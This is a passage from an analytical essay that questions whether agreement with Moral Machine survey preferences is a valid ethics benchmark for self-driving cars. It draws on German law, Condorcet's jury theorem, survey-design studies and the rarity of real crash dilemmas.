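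Driving does have common-sense cases, such as hitting a parked car to avoid a pedestrian. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a German commission, says that when harm is unavoidable, systems must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission had doubts even about this rule, because damaging property could cause an oil spill from a tanker or cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule because the rule was technically feasible and promised the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases. A benchmark made of such cases would have defensible answers if its makers specified the consequences carefully, but it would also be easy, and a system could get full marks and still pass cyclists far too closely.

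### From what people prefer to what a car should do

The second premise connects what people prefer with what is right. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, object that the Moral Machine data are descriptive. The data record what people, on average, say they would choose in hypothetical cases. To infer from this what a car ought to do is to commit the error, usually traced to David Hume, of deriving an "ought" from an "is".

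LaCroix finds this inference in the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues. Edmond Awad, who worked on both the voting system and the Moral Machine, had described the Moral Machine's original purpose as purely descriptive.

LaCroix and Luccioni are right that the inference has a gap, but the second premise would fill it if the majority's preference were a reliable sign of the better option. They therefore show that anyone who uses the benchmark must defend that premise, but not that the premise is false.

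The survey itself gives a better reason to doubt the majority's verdict. Respondents favoured sparing executives over homeless people, but Awad and colleagues, who collected the data, declined to endorse that ranking. So on social status, even they don't treat the majority's choice as the right answer.

LaCroix also reports a 2020 objection from Hubert Etienne, who argues that the Moral Machine's makers rely on what is socially acceptable when they should be asking what is fair or right, and that individual opinions on these dilemmas may be highly volatile. If opinion shifted over ten years, a system judged by majority agreement could become less ethically competent without any change in its software or its choices. That is much harder to accept in a test of whom a car may kill than in a test of manners.

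Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 14 requires states to secure Convention rights without discrimination on grounds such as sex, birth or other status. If most people in a country preferred to save the young, and the government let manufacturers program cars to hit the old instead, the old would have less protection than everyone else. Article 2 lists a few exceptions, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, but majority approval isn't one of them.

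Courts deciding negligence cases apply the standard of the "reasonable man" themselves rather than tallying people's opinions. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014), the UK Supreme Court explained that nobody can prove what the reasonable man would do by calling ordinary people as witnesses, even if they are all reasonable.

These legal arguments are limited because the Convention directly binds states, not carmakers, and because some lawyers read the state's duty to protect life as support for programming cars to minimise deaths. So the law gives strong reasons against weighting lives by age, sex or status, but much weaker reasons against programming cars to save the greater number.

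### If there are no moral facts

An anti-realist about ethics denies that there are moral facts independent of what people think or feel. On that view, survey data can't be a poor substitute for independent moral facts, because there are none. Developers can still try to make cars behave in ways that people accept, and the Moral Machine measures acceptance on a very large scale. The majority's preference would then be the closest thing to a right answer available.

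LaCroix accepts this reply but considers it beside the point. His complaint is about what researchers believe they are measuring. Some know that they are measuring social acceptability, but more often they present a sociological result as if it were an ethical one. Over time, he argues, people come to treat the proxy as the thing it was meant to measure. If the industry accepts good performance on trolley problems as the meaning of "ethical", a company can advertise an ethical car when it has shown only that the car's decisions agree with those of a particular set of people.

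This answer is not an objection to an honestly labelled benchmark. A researcher could report "distance from the average Moral Machine respondent" and claim nothing more. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend that the field talk about values instead of ethics, because the word "values" prompts people to ask whose values they are.

They also make a stronger claim, that benchmarking ethics is impossible if moral realism is false, because there would be no ground truth. That seems too strong. Spelling depends entirely on human convention, yet teachers can mark spelling tests because the conventions are settled. An anti-realist could likewise mark a system against settled moral conventions. Crash dilemmas are a poor source of such conventions, though, because respondents were almost evenly split, choosing to stay on course 53% of the time.

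Anti-realism also gives no special authority to majorities. If no moral claim states a fact, then "the car should follow the majority" doesn't state one either. Someone who disapproves of ranking people by social status can keep disapproving after she learns that most people disagree with her.

### Large crowds as evidence

Defenders of the second premise can take the opposite route. They can accept that some options really are better and treat votes as evidence about which. The Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea a precise form in 1785. Suppose an odd number $N$ of voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with probability $p$. The probability that the majority is correct is

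$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which those voters form a majority. As the number of voters grows, $P_N$ approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if $p$ is below it.

| Voters | Majority correct if $p$ = 0.51 | Majority correct if $p$ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
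| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of 10,001 voters is almost always right even if each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The Moral Machine has more than two million respondents, so if the theorem's conditions held, its majorities would be practically infallible and more reliable than any panel of ethicists.

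The same table shows that when voters are slightly less accurate than a coin flip, the majority is almost always wrong, and adding more voters makes an error more likely. Researchers therefore need to know whether $p$ is above or below one half, and the survey can't settle that. To estimate $p$, they would have to compare people's answers with the correct ones, which the survey was supposed to provide. They could test people on easy cases such as the cake, but success there is weak evidence of reliability on questions that divide philosophers.

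A majority is also less reliable when voters' errors are not independent. If 1,001 voters with $p$ = 0.51 belong to 91 groups of eleven, and the members of each group always vote alike, they are equivalent to 91 independent voters, and their majority is right about 58% of the time. People absorb moral views from families, religions and the media they share. The Moral Machine's clusters of countries with similar preferences suggest that any errors respondents made would often be shared too.

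If the theorem's conditions hold for the Moral Machine, the theorem supports saving executives over homeless people as much as it supports saving the young over the old. Someone who rejects the conclusion about executives has to say that respondents share a bias about status. To keep the conclusion about age, she then needs a reason from outside the theorem to think that they don't share a bias about age.

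Even if the conditions held, Condorcet's result would support a different score from $D$. If voters were independent and competent, a 75% majority would be overwhelming evidence that the car should spare the younger group, and the car should then do so every time. $D$ penalises that because it also rewards a system for matching the minority's share of the answers, and on Condorcet's assumptions those answers are mistakes.

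This defence is also incompatible with the anti-realist one, because Condorcet's voters can be right or wrong only if a correct answer exists independently of the vote.

### The public's right to decide

Using the majority's verdict can be defended on democratic grounds even if the majority is wrong. Someone has to choose the weights in a car's planner, and at present engineers and their employers do. The car endangers pedestrians who never bought it or agreed to its settings. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that companies also have a commercial reason to favour passengers, because people may not want to buy a car that might sacrifice them. When citizens disagree about who should bear a risk, and nobody can prove the others wrong, a vote treats them as equals in a way that a manufacturer's private decision does not.

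This is a good reason to give the public a say, but it does not show that the majority's verdict is correct. An election gives the winner a right to govern without showing that she was the best candidate. Similarly, a fair public decision could require a car to follow a rule even if the rule were mistaken. A car that complied would be acting with authority, but its compliance would not show that it was ethically competent.

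The Moral Machine is also a poor substitute for a public decision, because averaging its respondents' preferences does not give the will of any actual electorate. The respondents were self-selected and spread across the world, had no debate beforehand, and could not vote anyone out afterwards.

The Moral Machine's makers have defended a more modest claim, that public views should inform policy without dictating it. In their 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues argued that an ethical solution would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. That is plausible, and it gives governments a reason to survey the public. For example, a minister who plans to forbid any preference for children would benefit from knowing how many voters want one. But if the public's view is only one consideration, policymakers can have good reasons to depart from it. A benchmark that counts every departure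 as an error is inconsistent with this position because it treats the public's view as the final answer.

### When obeying the rule worsens the score

Germany's government sought ethical advice on automated driving and then legislated. A former constitutional judge chaired the fourteen-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, car industry executives and the head of a consumer federation. The commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

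The commission drew on a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. The court held that sacrificing innocent passengers to save others would treat them as mere instruments. The commission thought programming a car in advance was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand. A rule that minimises casualties could be acceptable on the same grounds if it lowers the risk to every road user equally.

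Even so, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on what should happen when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save.

In 2021 the German parliament wrote the part about personal features into law. According to the Library of Congress (2021), an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If injury to people is unavoidable, the system must not weight them by personal characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the law does not expressly forbid comparing numbers of victims. Anyone who defends the majority-agreement standard on democratic grounds has to account for an elected parliament's rejection of some of the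 survey's strongest preferences.

Now consider a car that obeys this rule and otherwise agrees with the survey perfectly. It gives no weight to age, gender, fitness or social status, and it matches the human AMCEs for the other five factors. Its distance from the human values then comes entirely from the four factors it ignores. The human value for age is 0.49. The other three appear only in a chart, so suppose they are 0.12 for gender, 0.16 for fitness and 0.34 for status, which fits the chart's order. Then

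$$D = \sqrt{0.49^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.16^2 + 0.34^2} = \sqrt{0.3957} \approx 0.63$$

The commission's list of personal features omits social status. If the car matches the survey on status too, $D$ is about 0.53. The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed figures, because ignoring age alone gives a $D$ of 0.49. A car that discriminated by age, gender, fitness and status exactly as respondents did would get a perfect score of 0.

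A third car favours executives over homeless people twice as strongly as respondents did and matches them on everything else. With the same assumed figures, its $D$ is 0.34, so it ranks above the car that obeys the rule. This ranking would also hold with different figures, because the human value for status is below 0.49.

The commission's rule on animals would add to the penalty. A car that always saves people over pets has an AMCE of 1 for species. If the human value were 0.6, for example, the law-abiding car's $D$ would rise from 0.63 to about 0.75.

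A defender could remove the four factors from the benchmark and compute $D$ from the remaining five. The first law-abiding car would then score 0, as it should. But the reason for removing them comes from the commission and the law. Respondents expressed clear preferences about age and status, and the revised benchmark would disregard those preferences because they conflict with a principle. The majority-agreement standard does not allow a principle to determine which majorities count.

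The public may also be right and the commission wrong, at least about age. A preference for the young differs from a preference for women, because nearly everyone is young first and old later. Over a whole life, a person might accept more risk at eighty in return for less at eight, an argument that resembles the commission's about vaccination. It is far from decisive, because people who are already eighty when the cars arrive would get the extra risk without the earlier benefit. But unlike the size of the majority, it bears on whether the preference is fair.

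### From the survey to the road

The Moral Machine records majority preferences only in a narrow sense, because visitors could not choose the equal treatment that the German rule requires. Someone who thought a person's gender should make no difference still had to save either the man or the woman.

LaCroix and Luccioni's long tail problem challenges the claim that good choices in crash dilemmas amount to ethical competence. A vehicle can meet endlessly many situations, and no dataset contains all the rare ones. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, while a car may kill someone. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if moral facts existed. This goes too far, since driving examiners also judge people from a small sample of roads, and their verdicts are still useful. But examiners choose roads like those the learner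 will use, whereas crash dilemmas are unusual in driving, so a good score on them is little evidence of how a vehicle will handle other situations.

A system could also get a perfect score without any ethical reasoning. A programmer could give each feature a weight copied from the survey and have the program choose randomly in each case, with the matching probabilities. With suitable weights, the program would reproduce all nine human values and have a $D$ of 0. It would save the younger group about three times in four, but in any particular crash it could save them because of the random number it generated.

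## Whether the surveys capture what people judge

Even if the majority's judgement is the right target, a small distance from the Moral Machine's values shows agreement with that judgement only if the survey recorded it accurately. Its accuracy depends on who answered, which answers the site allowed, what respondents imagined as they clicked, and how researchers averaged the responses.

### Who answered

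The Moral Machine's respondents selected themselves, so the data leave out people without internet access, people who read none of its ten languages, and people with no interest in the subject. The survey's forty million decisions make random error tiny, but more responses from the same kind of visitor would not correct any bias from this self-selection.

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) provides a partial test of whether self-selection skewed the Moral Machine's results. Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, roughly matching each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed attention checks. About half of these had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill, with the groups differing in only one factor. Bigman and Gray report that the answers closely matched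 the Moral Machine's global results, so self-selection probably did not reverse the main preferences, at least in these two countries.

The preferences differ in strength, however. In the new samples, 87.7% chose to save women over men, which corresponds to an AMCE of 0.75, whereas the Moral Machine's preference for women is weak. One likely reason is that Bigman and Gray's participants had only gender to go on, so even a faint preference could settle the answer. On the Moral Machine, the same person could decide by who was crossing legally instead.

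The check does not cover other regions, where preferences differ in strength, so the global average depends on how many respondents each region contributes. Suppose the AMCE for age is 0.6 in one region and 0.2 in another. If 90% of respondents come from the first region, the global value is 0.56. If the regions contribute equally, it is 0.40. The same language model, with a value of 0.40, would differ from the first average by 0.16 and match the second. Researchers could reweight the answers to match the world's population, but only about half a million respondents gave their demographic details, and reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as an interest in moral puzzles.

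### When people may choose equality

Bigman and Gray gave the other half of their participants a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 97.9% chose it, and when they were children and elderly people, about 80% did. Equality was the most common answer on every factor except number, where most people still wanted the car to save the larger group.

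These answers would greatly change the benchmark's target. If each vote for equality counts as a coin toss between the two groups, the AMCE is at most 0.02 for gender and about 0.20 for age. A car that ignored age, as the German ban on weighing personal features requires, would then miss the target for age by at most about 0.20, compared with 0.49 under the Moral Machine's value.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who made the Moral Machine, object to the wording of the options in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same issue of *Nature*. The first two options said that the car would kill one group to save the other, while the third did not mention killing. Awad and colleagues suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as well and attracted fewer votes.

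Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. According to the reply, support for equality on half of the questions was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. Some of that drop may come from the change of sample, since the second study used a convenience panel. Wording clearly could matter too, but it doesn't seem to matter enough to overturn the result for gender, fitness or status.

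In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided by features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, and the other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

The reply also argues that respondents who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. Every dilemma involved at least two factors, so they could have decided by another one, and if millions had done this, age would have come last among the nine factors. But if half of the respondents had ignored age and the other half had always saved the young, the AMCE would be 0.50, almost exactly the published value. So that value doesn't show that most respondents used age.

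The reply's best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor, and set a slider to its midpoint to say that both sides should count equally. The analysis covers 585,531 users. The table compares their most common answers with those of Bigman and Gray's participants.

| Factor | Bigman and Gray, equality allowed | Moral Machine sliders |
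|---|---|---|
| Species | not asked | save humans |
| Number | save more people | save more people |
| Age | equality | save the young |
| Law | equality at first; spare the lawful after rewording | save the lawful |
| Status, fitness, gender, relation to vehicle, intervention | equality | equality |

The sliders were also biased, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference calculated from the 13 forced choices. A user who had just saved several children found the age slider already set towards the young. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at users who had moved each slider. But for at least one factor, just 190,862 users moved the slider, about a third of the total, and they may not have moved it as far as they would have if it had no preset position. Bigman and Gray's question probably biases answers in the other direction, towards equality,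 because that is the respectable answer.

Because the two methods have opposite biases, the findings they agree on deserve the most trust. People want a car to save more lives, and when they are free to say so, they do not want it to weigh social status, fitness or gender. The reply concedes the point about status, suggesting that the forced choices may show an implicit bias against lower-status victims and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. Takemoto's preference distance nevertheless uses the forced-choice value for status as one of its nine targets. It remains unsettled how people want a car to treat age.

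### Passengers, pedestrians and the clock

Visitors to the Moral Machine may imagine themselves as the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In seven studies with more than 12,000 decisions, reported in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested whether this affects their answers. In the first study, Americans decided whether a self-driving car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. The researchers randomly told them to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and gave them either 5 or 30 seconds to decide. Of those given 5 seconds, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds.

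That comparison is flawed because Frank and colleagues dropped a quarter of the participants. They excluded people who overran the short limit by two seconds or more, and people who answered in under seven seconds when they had thirty. How fast people decide therefore partly determined who remained in each group.

The seventh study avoids the problem because the software enforced the time limits and the team kept everyone in the analysis. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people judged 28 dilemmas from each of the three positions. The dilemmas varied in the number of people on each side, whether children were present and whether the pedestrians were jaywalking. The table gives the share of decisions to sacrifice the pedestrians.

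| Imagined position | Under 5 seconds | Under 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 54.9% | 57.9% |

Given a minute to think, the same people mostly chose to sacrifice the passengers when they imagined being pedestrians, and the pedestrians when they imagined being passengers. Their preference for sparing pedestrians, measured as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), fell from +0.14 in the first case to −0.16 in the second. A benchmark built from the answers they gave as pedestrians would penalise a system for agreeing with the answers they gave as passengers.

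Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, found a narrower effect. They put 184 people into virtual-reality scenes as passengers, observers or pedestrians, showed them both of the car's options, and asked which was more acceptable. Perspective made no detectable difference when the car had to hit either a group with children in it or a larger group of adults, or when it had to hit either a few people on the pavement or twice as many on the road.

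Perspective did matter in one scene that set two people in the car against two pedestrians. When the car could avoid the pedestrians by veering towards a parked van, nearly everyone wanted it to do so. When it had to veer towards a cliff edge instead, opinion was about evenly divided. Passengers were much less willing to accept this than observers, whose odds of accepting it were 5.3 times as high. In a second study, 368 people judged simple animations online, and their perspective affected what they wanted from human drivers but made little difference to what they wanted from self-driving cars.

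The two papers cast most doubt on the Moral Machine's estimate of how people weigh passengers against pedestrians, because people favour themselves when a scenario clearly puts their own life at stake. The preference for saving more people looks much more robust. In the Danish study, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 4.6 times as high with four passengers in the car as with one.

Kallioinen and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 44 for the cliff scenario and 50 for the choice between children and adults. The Moral Machine gives every answer the same weight, however unsure the respondent was.

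Telling survey participants to answer as observers may not make them impartial. In the six online studies by Frank and colleagues, observers answered much as passengers did, perhaps, the team suggests, because most of them often travelled by car. Surveys of such populations would then give pedestrians too little weight. This would weaken one defence of the surveys, which is that only the unhurried answer of an impartial observer is a moral judgement and other answers are reflexes or self-interest. The defence is otherwise reasonable, since engineers also program cars at leisure.

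How people drive is weaker evidence against the surveys. In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross put 16 drivers in a simulator, where a truck pulled out from behind a school bus into their lane just as their brakes failed. Afterwards, 11 of the 16 said the most ethical action was one that would have spared the bus, but only seven had spared it. With so few drivers, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29). None of them described the event as an ethical choice, so even a larger study might reveal more about reflexes than about errors in the surveys.

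### Approving of a car and buying it

In the 2016 studies by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but did not want such a car for themselves. If the standard is "what most people prefer", whether such a car meets it depends on whether people are asked what they approve of or what they want for themselves.

This need not mean respondents are confused, since a person can support a tax and still hope to avoid paying it. Her support is better evidence of what she thinks is right than her hope, which reflects what she wants for herself. Moral Machine respondents are asked what the car should do, which is closer to the question about approval. So the finding doesn't undermine the survey as a record of moral judgement. But the practical case for following the survey is that people will accept cars that behave as they say cars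 should, and the finding weakens that case because a manufacturer that built such a car might find few buyers.

The gap between the two answers may also depend on the perspective people take. Kallioinen and colleagues cite a suggestion by Martin and colleagues that the gap could disappear if people explicitly considered the situation both as passengers and as pedestrians. They also cite an experiment in which people programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people driving in a simulator were.

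### What the picture shows

Small details of a drawing can change how people answer a survey. In their fifth study, Frank and colleagues showed 302 people a drawing of a car that had to kill either its passenger or a pedestrian, and randomly placed the passenger in the front or back seat. The car drove itself and the drawing had no steering wheel, so the seat should have made no difference. Yet among participants who imagined being the passenger, 18.4% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian when the passenger sat in the front, compared with 44.9% when the passenger sat in the back. Frank and colleagues think people hold someone in the "driver's seat" partly responsible.

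In the next study, a pedestrian crossed on a red light. The team expected participants to spare him less often than a pedestrian who was crossing properly, but they spared him more often. The team later realised that people might have thought the red light in the drawing was for the car. In the Danish study, they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrians, and jaywalking multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.6. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the new drawing may not explain the whole reversal. But a benchmark built on the first drawing would have recorded a preference for saving jaywalkers.

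*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting traffic situations. One group of 103 people, mostly students, saw them as black-and-white schematic drawings, and another group of 101 saw them as 3D animations. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each of ten considerations was to the car's decision. Half of the situations were critical, such as brake failure at a crosswalk, and half were ordinary, such as passing a wheelchair user on a narrow road. In the ordinary situations, the average rating for avoiding damage to the car was 3.8 with drawings and 3.1 with animations, while the rating for physical harm to people was 3.6 with drawings and 3.8 with animations. In the critical situations, the rating for the pedestrian's moral responsibility was 3.1 with drawings and 3.6 with animations.

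Gros and colleagues conclude that animation makes people more utilitarian. That reading is doubtful, because animation raised ratings for whose fault the danger was and for the social status of the people involved, and a utilitarian who wants to minimise harm has no obvious reason to care more about either. Animation may instead make the people in the scene more vivid. It also made harmless scenes look dangerous to more participants, since 50% of those who saw animations recognised the ordinary situations as not critical, compared with 60% of those who saw drawings.

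The study can't show that presentation changes what majorities choose, because participants made no choices. The two groups also took part about a year apart, and the animations added movement, colour, depth and background detail at once, so, as the team acknowledges, the difference can't be attributed to 3D alone. The back-seat experiment is better evidence that presentation matters, because Frank and colleagues assigned people to the drawings at random and changed only one thing.

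### When the average and the majority disagree

Even with a perfect sample and perfectly clear pictures, an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what most people prefer, because it combines how many people favour a feature with how often that feature decides their choices. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) demonstrate this in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* for elections, where political scientists often read AMCEs as the preferences of a majority.

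In a hypothetical survey, three people choose which of two groups a car should save. Each group is, independently and at random, young or old, large or small, and crossing legally or illegally. Ann always saves the younger group, and tosses a coin if both are the same age. Ben and Carla save the larger group. If the sizes are equal, they save the group crossing legally, and if the groups don't differ in that either, they save the older one. If the groups match in all three respects, they toss a coin.

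Half the time, a young group faces an old one, and Ann saves it. The rest of the time it faces another young group and survives half of these cases. It therefore survives 75% of the time, an old group survives 25% of the time, and Ann's effect for youth is +0.5. For Ben, age matters only when the groups tie on size and legality, which happens a quarter of the time, and also differ in age, which happens in half of those cases. So age decides one choice in eight, always against the young:

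$$\underbrace{\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{young group}} - \underbrace{\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)}_{\text{old group}} = -0.125$$

Carla's effect is the same, and the average over the three is

$$\text{AMCE} = \frac{0.5 - 0.125 - 0.125}{3} \approx +0.08$$

The survey reports a preference for the young, although two of the three people would save the old if everything else were equal.

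*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE as a well-defined quantity, the effect of a feature on a candidate's expected share of the vote. In the example, being young does raise a group's expected share by about 8 percentage points, which a campaign manager would want to know. But the majority-agreement standard concerns what most people prefer, and expected vote share does not determine that.

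The Moral Machine is less exposed to this problem than most conjoint surveys, because each of its main dilemmas is about one factor. In an age dilemma, one group is always younger and both have the same number of characters. Ben and Carla would find a tie on size and turn to legality. If the groups differ in legality in a share $q$ of the age dilemmas, independently of age, Ben and Carla save the old in all the others. Each then has an effect of $-(1-q)$, while Ann's is +1, so

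$$\text{AMCE} = \frac{1 - 2(1-q)}{3} = \frac{2q-1}{3}$$

The sign is wrong only if $q$ is above one half. But the site also randomises which group dies if the car stays on course and which dies if it swerves, so the two groups always differ in this respect. Someone whose first rule is that the car should never swerve would decide every case by that rule, and her view about age would not affect her answers.

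The larger an AMCE is, the fewer respondents can hold the opposite preference. In a dilemma that always sets young against old, one person's effect is at most 1, and it is below 0 for anyone who favours the old. If respondents count equally, an AMCE of $a$ therefore means that fewer than $1-a$ of them can be opponents. For age, the limit is 51%, and the share of opponents could approach it only if their choices barely reflected their preference and everyone else always saved the young. A majority for saving the old is thus nearly impossible among the Moral Machine's respondents. For staying on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, the limit is 94%, so the published value does not establish which option most respondents would favour, all else being equal.

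## Whether dilemmas represent the choices made in driving

A score on crash dilemmas is evidence of how ethically a vehicle drives only if the dilemmas resemble its other ethical decisions, or if its choices in them predict those decisions. Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated both public and academic discussion. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez call arguments from crash dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use and conclude that they should not inform engineering or policy. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues propose common-sense driving tests instead in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021).

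### How rarely a car has to choose a victim

Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on the law of automated driving, argued in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that real dilemmas will be very rare. Most crashes today involve a human driver who was speeding, drunk, tired, texting or slow to brake. A car good enough to replace human drivers would make few of these mistakes, so it would seldom have to choose between victims. Smith complained that journalists, regulators and academics nevertheless asked him most often whom the car should kill.

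Rebecca Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) goes further, arguing that a car in working order never faces the dilemma because an emergency stop is always its best response. A car that swerves can't brake as hard, because steering uses some of the tyres' limited grip. According to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich sees a tension in the dilemmas, because a car going too fast to avoid a crash probably can't make a meaningful choice about whom to hit either. The Moral Machine's dilemmas avoid Davnall's objection only because the brakes have failed in every one, which makes them possible but even rarer.

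Even rare dilemmas would occur in a large enough fleet. Samuel Schwartz, whose argument appears in Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, points out that people drive some 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a car met a dilemma once in 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year, and the software would have to do something in each. His rate is illustrative rather than measured. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.35 million road deaths a year, about 1,350 times the number of dilemmas at that rate.

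The public may still care about rare cases. Nyholm recounts that in 2016 a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first, and had to retract the statement after an outcry. So a carmaker may well need a policy on dilemmas, even if the policy reveals little about how its cars ordinarily drive.

### Known outcomes and two options

Nyholm and Jilles Smids published an early critique of the comparison with trolleys in 2016, which Nyholm summarises in his later chapter. In a trolley case, everyone knows that diverting the trolley will save five people and kill one, whereas a car has to estimate what might happen. Smith asks how it could immediately know how many people are in the next vehicle, their condition, or what another driver is about to do. The car may also fail to recognise what is in front of it. In their review of American crash and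 test reports, Chen and colleagues identify errors of perception and classification as the main technical failures. In a real emergency, the software might therefore have to choose between a path with a 3% chance of hitting a cyclist and another with a 1% chance of hitting a van carrying an unknown number of passengers.

Nyholm and Smids also object that trolley cases leave out responsibility. When students ask whether they would go to prison for pushing the man off the footbridge, philosophy teachers usually tell them to set the question aside, but nobody can do that after a real crash. Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, Tesla denied all responsibility when a man died in one of its cars that year, and Uber offered Elaine Herzberg's family a financial settlement.

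Responsibility may also affect whom a car should protect. Nyholm cites Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who argue that someone whose recklessness caused the danger may be more liable to bear the harm than people who took care. In the standard trolley cases, everyone is equally innocent. The Moral Machine improves on this by having some pedestrians cross on a red light, but its characters can't be at fault for the danger in any other way.

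Two options are also too few to represent driving. A car can vary how hard it brakes and how far it steers, and adjust both half a second later. Krügel and Uhl let people position a car between two other road users, and a question with two options could not have recorded how far they moved it. Smith suggests that engineers stop trying to find the right victim and instead assign weights to general rules for emergencies, such as slowing down, avoiding people, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane. He accepts that such rules will sometimes fail.

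### A crosswalk, repeated across a fleet

Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford and was surprised that they spent lab meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. He came to find this question harder than the trolley problem, as he explains in *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, an essay for The Conversation. Above walking pace, a car can't be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second. But nobody wants cars that never exceed walking pace, so someone has to decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable for the sake of getting around.

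The approach speed determines which children the car can stop for. If the car takes $t$ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate $a$, its stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h and 19 metres from 50 km/h. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time. The faster car hits her at about 29 km/h unless it swerves, perhaps into someone else. A crash dilemma starts at this point, after the car has already chosen its speed, which was the decision that mattered most.

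The philosopher Allen Wood makes the same complaint about trolley cases in general. He thinks the real moral issue in many of them is how anyone let the situation arise. Nyholm reports that Wood approves of the novelist Dorothy Allison's response to a similar puzzle, in which a single lifeboat can reach either one person or five. She refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

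Himmelreich also points out that a hasty human driver endangers only the people on his own route, while an engineer's setting governs every car that runs the software. He writes that "algorithms become policy". Suryana and colleagues similarly contrast human drivers, who settle such trade-offs intuitively and case by case, with automated vehicles, which need a systematic way to settle them.

Suppose that 100,000 cars each pass 50 crosswalks a day, and that approaching more slowly adds two seconds each time and lowers the chance of hitting someone by one in 100 million. Neither passengers nor pedestrians would notice the difference. Over a year, the slower approach would prevent about 18 collisions and add about a million hours of travel time, or some 56,000 hours per collision prevented. Whether preventing those collisions justifies the added travel time is an ethical question, and a system's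 responses to every crash dilemma might not show how it would make this choice.

On these made-up figures, the crosswalk setting is a graver decision than the dilemma, so even an ethics benchmark that concentrates on the gravest decisions, however rare, would have reason to include it. A car that passes one crosswalk per mile passes 12 billion of them for every dilemma at Schwartz's rate, and the slower approach prevents 120 collisions over that distance. The real figures could be very different, but dilemmas would have to be far more common than Schwartz supposes to matter as much.

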